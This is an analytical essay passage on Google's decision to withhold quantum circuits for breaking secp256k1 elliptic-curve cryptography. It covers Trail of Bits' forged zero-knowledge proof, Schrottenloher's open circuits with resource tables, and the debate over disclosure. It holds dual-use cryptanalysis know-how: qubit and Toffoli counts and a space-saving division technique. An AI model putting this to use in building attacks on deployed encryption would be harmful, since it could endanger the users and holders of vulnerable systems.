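The proof covers one point addition, and readers had to accept Google's account of the rest. In *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software accepts that the remaining steps use well-established methods but notes that Google's paper doesn't fully analyse how errors build up over 28 additions. If each addition failed 1% of the time and the errors added up, up to 28% of runs would fail, which would slow an attacker but not stop the attack.

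The proof does not cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits either. That figure depends on the assumption that a machine far larger than any in existence would make only about one error in 1,000 operations. The 20-fold improvement is partly due to a change of hardware, because the earlier estimate of about 9 million qubits was for a machine that computes with light.

The proof revealed a little about the method, including its technique of handling several bits at a time. Babbush and colleagues didn't expect this to help attackers, since other recent papers had used the same techniques. They also noted the irony that the proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.

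In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof, forged without a quantum computer, that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. Google's tester didn't check that every operation in the circuit file had a valid code. An operation with an invalid code could run without being counted, so a circuit with almost 6 million Toffoli gates was counted as having none.

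The tester also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as both input and output, which let the forger erase qubits. A real quantum circuit can't do this, because its gates must be reversible. By erasing qubits, the forger avoided having to clear intermediate results and got the count down to 1,164, which is 11 fewer than Google's best.

Babbush and colleagues fixed the software in a revision dated 15 April. The forgery showed that someone could have cheated, but it did not show that Google had. Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits had found the flaws only because Google published the tester with good documentation. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for trust. Readers who would otherwise have trusted scientific experts now have to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

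### Aaronson's comparison with fission

In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, published around the end of 2025, Aaronson predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break real encryption. He compared them with Frisch and Peierls, who kept their 1940 bomb calculation out of the journals, and called this the clearest warning he could give in public. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) cited the warning as a reason to replace vulnerable encryption urgently, an example of how even a vague hint can be informative if it comes from someone who might know more.

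Aaronson thought of Frisch and Peierls again when he heard about Google's result before its release. But he reports in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the security experts he most respects strongly disagreed. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. If publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

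The comparison doesn't fit Google's decision very well, because Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret, while Google published its estimate and kept the method secret. One reader of Aaronson's blog also objected that Frisch and Peierls were hiding that a bomb was possible, whereas physicists already expect large quantum computers to be possible.

Aaronson doubted that withholding the circuits would help much, since other groups might soon find them once they knew such circuits existed. Another reader recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on a conventional system but withheld the details, and somebody else worked them out within a week.

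### Schrottenloher's open circuits

On 1 June 2026, Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which describes two circuits similar to Google's, and released the code. The table below lists the resources needed for one addition, taken from his preprint. The totals for the whole algorithm come from applying the formula above and adding the 16 qubits that select the ready-made point.

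| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Qubits, whole algorithm | Toffoli gates, whole algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 1,208 | 72 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,441 | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 1,462 | 58 million |

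Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

The hardest part of adding two points is multiplying and dividing 256-bit numbers. Division uses Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly simplifies a pair of numbers by steps such as halving and subtracting. A circuit normally updates a second pair alongside the first to build up the answer, so it needs room for four numbers. Schrottenloher's circuit works through the first pair alone, records each step as a string of bits, and then replays the steps on the second pair. This saves space, and the replay can do the multiplication directly.

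Schrottenloher tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs. To save time, he simulated standard parts, such as adders, with ordinary arithmetic, whereas Google's tester simulated every gate. Google's test was stricter in this respect, but anyone can inspect and improve Schrottenloher's design. Google's proof covered only the curve secp256k1, while Schrottenloher also gives gate counts for curves based on other primes. Circuits for those curves need about 50% more Toffoli gates because they can't exploit the special form of secp256k1's prime.

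### Why the secret didn't last

Craig Gidney, a member of the Google team, had found the more efficient method of adding points about a year earlier. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, which he posted the day Schrottenloher's preprint came out, Gidney (2026) says he had meant to publish the method as usual. Others questioned whether this was wise, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. The team didn't expect the method to stay secret through the year.

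Google researchers had already published the main technique, a way to multiply in less space. It appeared a few months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, decoded quantum interferometry, which also depends on multiplication. Anyone who read that paper alongside the new result could "put two and two together", as Gidney says Schrottenloher did.

A developer that wants to hide one result may therefore have to hide every other result that uses the same component. This is difficult for a company that publishes regularly.

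Gidney gives three further reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide attention could multiply the number working on it by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Finally, criminals and governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

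The attention soon led to better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest to design a point addition circuit that needs fewer resources. This is apparently the contest that Gidney says people were creating because of Google's paper. More than 100 participants used AI agents to propose changes, and a program checked each submission. By 26 July the best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates.

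The contest set a slightly easier task, because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas Shor's algorithm selects it with qubits. A version adapted to Shor's algorithm used 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million Toffoli gates, still fewer of both than either of Google's circuits, and gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. Long and colleagues caution that different counting rules prevent a strict comparison. One of them, Justin Drake, also co-wrote Google's paper. Withholding the circuits clearly didn't stop people from working on the problem, though open publication might have attracted just as much work.

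### Was a two-month delay worth having?

The argument for delaying publication is that some companies may not replace their encryption in time. Gidney thinks a quantum computer that can break codes is unlikely to arrive within a few years, but puts the chance above 10%. Hardware makers are at particular risk because their products are hard to change after sale. If companies are late, publishing circuits that help attackers a little could do more harm than good.

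But nobody can use the circuits without a machine that can run them. According to Aaronson, programmable quantum computers had hundreds of physical qubits when Google made its announcement. Having to wait from 31 March to 1 June for the circuits did not delay an attacker, who would still have needed years to build the machine.

Secrecy would have protected people only if it had lasted until such a machine existed. Google plans to finish replacing its vulnerable encryption by 2029, a deadline that Valsorda counted as 33 months away. A secret has at least a 50% chance of lasting 33 months only if the chance of someone rediscovering it each month is about 2% or less. With several groups working on the problem and the main technique already in print, the real monthly chance was probably much higher.

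Google's approach looks better than saying nothing. Defenders got a credible estimate, and some acted on it. Symbolic Software immediately advised its clients to design new systems with encryption that resists quantum computers, even though it disliked relying on circuits that outsiders could not examine. Open publication would have given defenders the same warning and let them check it properly. The argument over what to publish may also have delayed the warning, although Gidney says he often takes months to write up a result.

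Gidney's conclusion is therefore right for his own result, but not for every case. A short delay is more useful when a repair takes only weeks, as with ordinary software flaws. It might also be useful if a code-breaking machine already existed and people were rushing to move their money to safer accounts. Gidney thinks it would then be foolish for a team to announce that it alone knew a more efficient attack, so the team might do better to warn defenders privately.

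Google had urged other research teams to follow its example, but most seem to have continued as before. In the same week as Google's announcement, a group at Caltech openly published a way to correct errors with fewer qubits. Aaronson reports the group's estimate that about 25,000 physical qubits might be enough to break Bitcoin's signatures, though such a machine would probably take days. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) followed in April. Work on the limits of such circuits continued in November with *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026).

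Schrottenloher followed the earlier practice of making results fully reproducible and did not address Google's arguments for secrecy. In *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, the consultant Ivezic (2026) agreed with Gidney that researchers should publish, because companies need estimates they can verify.

Google has a strong reputation, but Symbolic Software worries that if Google's approach became normal, less reliable organisations could also demand that people accept a proof and stop asking for details. The industry is also not waiting for defenders to catch up. In late April, Aaronson wrote in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that the companies racing to build large quantum computers had no plans to slow down.

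### Other ways to check a hidden method

A zero-knowledge proof suits a quantum circuit because the circuit is a file that a computer can test. Such a proof can't establish how much electricity a real chip uses. Extropic could perhaps prove that a secret layout for its Z1 chip performs well in a particular simulation, but readers would still have to trust the simulation's model of the transistors.

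A developer could instead let vetted replicators examine the method under a confidentiality agreement, much as biologists now give approved researchers access to dangerous details. Replicators could have checked all of Google's calculation, including the estimate of physical qubits. They could also measure a chip's power consumption. Everyone else would learn only their verdict. The method might leak through the replicators, and in a small field the people best qualified to check the work may well be competitors. Rivals would also learn from a favourable verdict that the goal was achievable.

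Delayed release gives everyone the details eventually. Until then, outsiders can verify only what the developer has proved, and rivals know that there is something to find. If the developer publishes a hash of the file when it announces the result, anyone can later check that the released file is the same one, so the developer can wait without losing credit for the discovery. Scientists used to do something similar with anagrams. Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the solution two years later. The anagram could show that he had the idea first, but not that the idea was correct.

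Trail of Bits says that current practice for software flaws is to publish the details about 30 days after a fix is available, and that a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute. Replacing a cryptosystem takes years, so a developer would need a different deadline. A delay with no promised end can easily become permanent, so the developer could promise to publish on a fixed date, or earlier if someone else publishes an equivalent method.

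Once a machine exists, its developer can give outsiders remote access to run their own programs. This works best for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. If a quantum computer finds the private key for a public key that a tester has just created, the tester can confirm the answer instantly without knowing anything about the circuits.

Remote access would prove much less about Extropic's Z1. A user could check the quality of its output, but she might not notice if an ordinary GPU produced similar output instead. She also couldn't measure energy use over the internet, so somebody would have to attach a meter to the machine. Remote users could learn about the chip's speed and typical errors, which might help a rival, but they wouldn't see its layout. The developer would also see users' programs unless it took steps to protect them.

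These options can be combined. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder as part of a code of practice for AI safety research. The ladder is meant to reconcile openness with the need to protect dangerous information and commercial secrets. A hardware developer would need its own version, which could set a separate level for each layer. Extropic has already published Z1's wiring rule, so anyone can check algorithms against it. If it showed its power measurements only to approved engineers, everyone else would have to trust those engineers about energy use. It could share the layouts only with insiders and the foundry.

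Ways to verify a result are of little use if nobody does the checking. In a small pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim.
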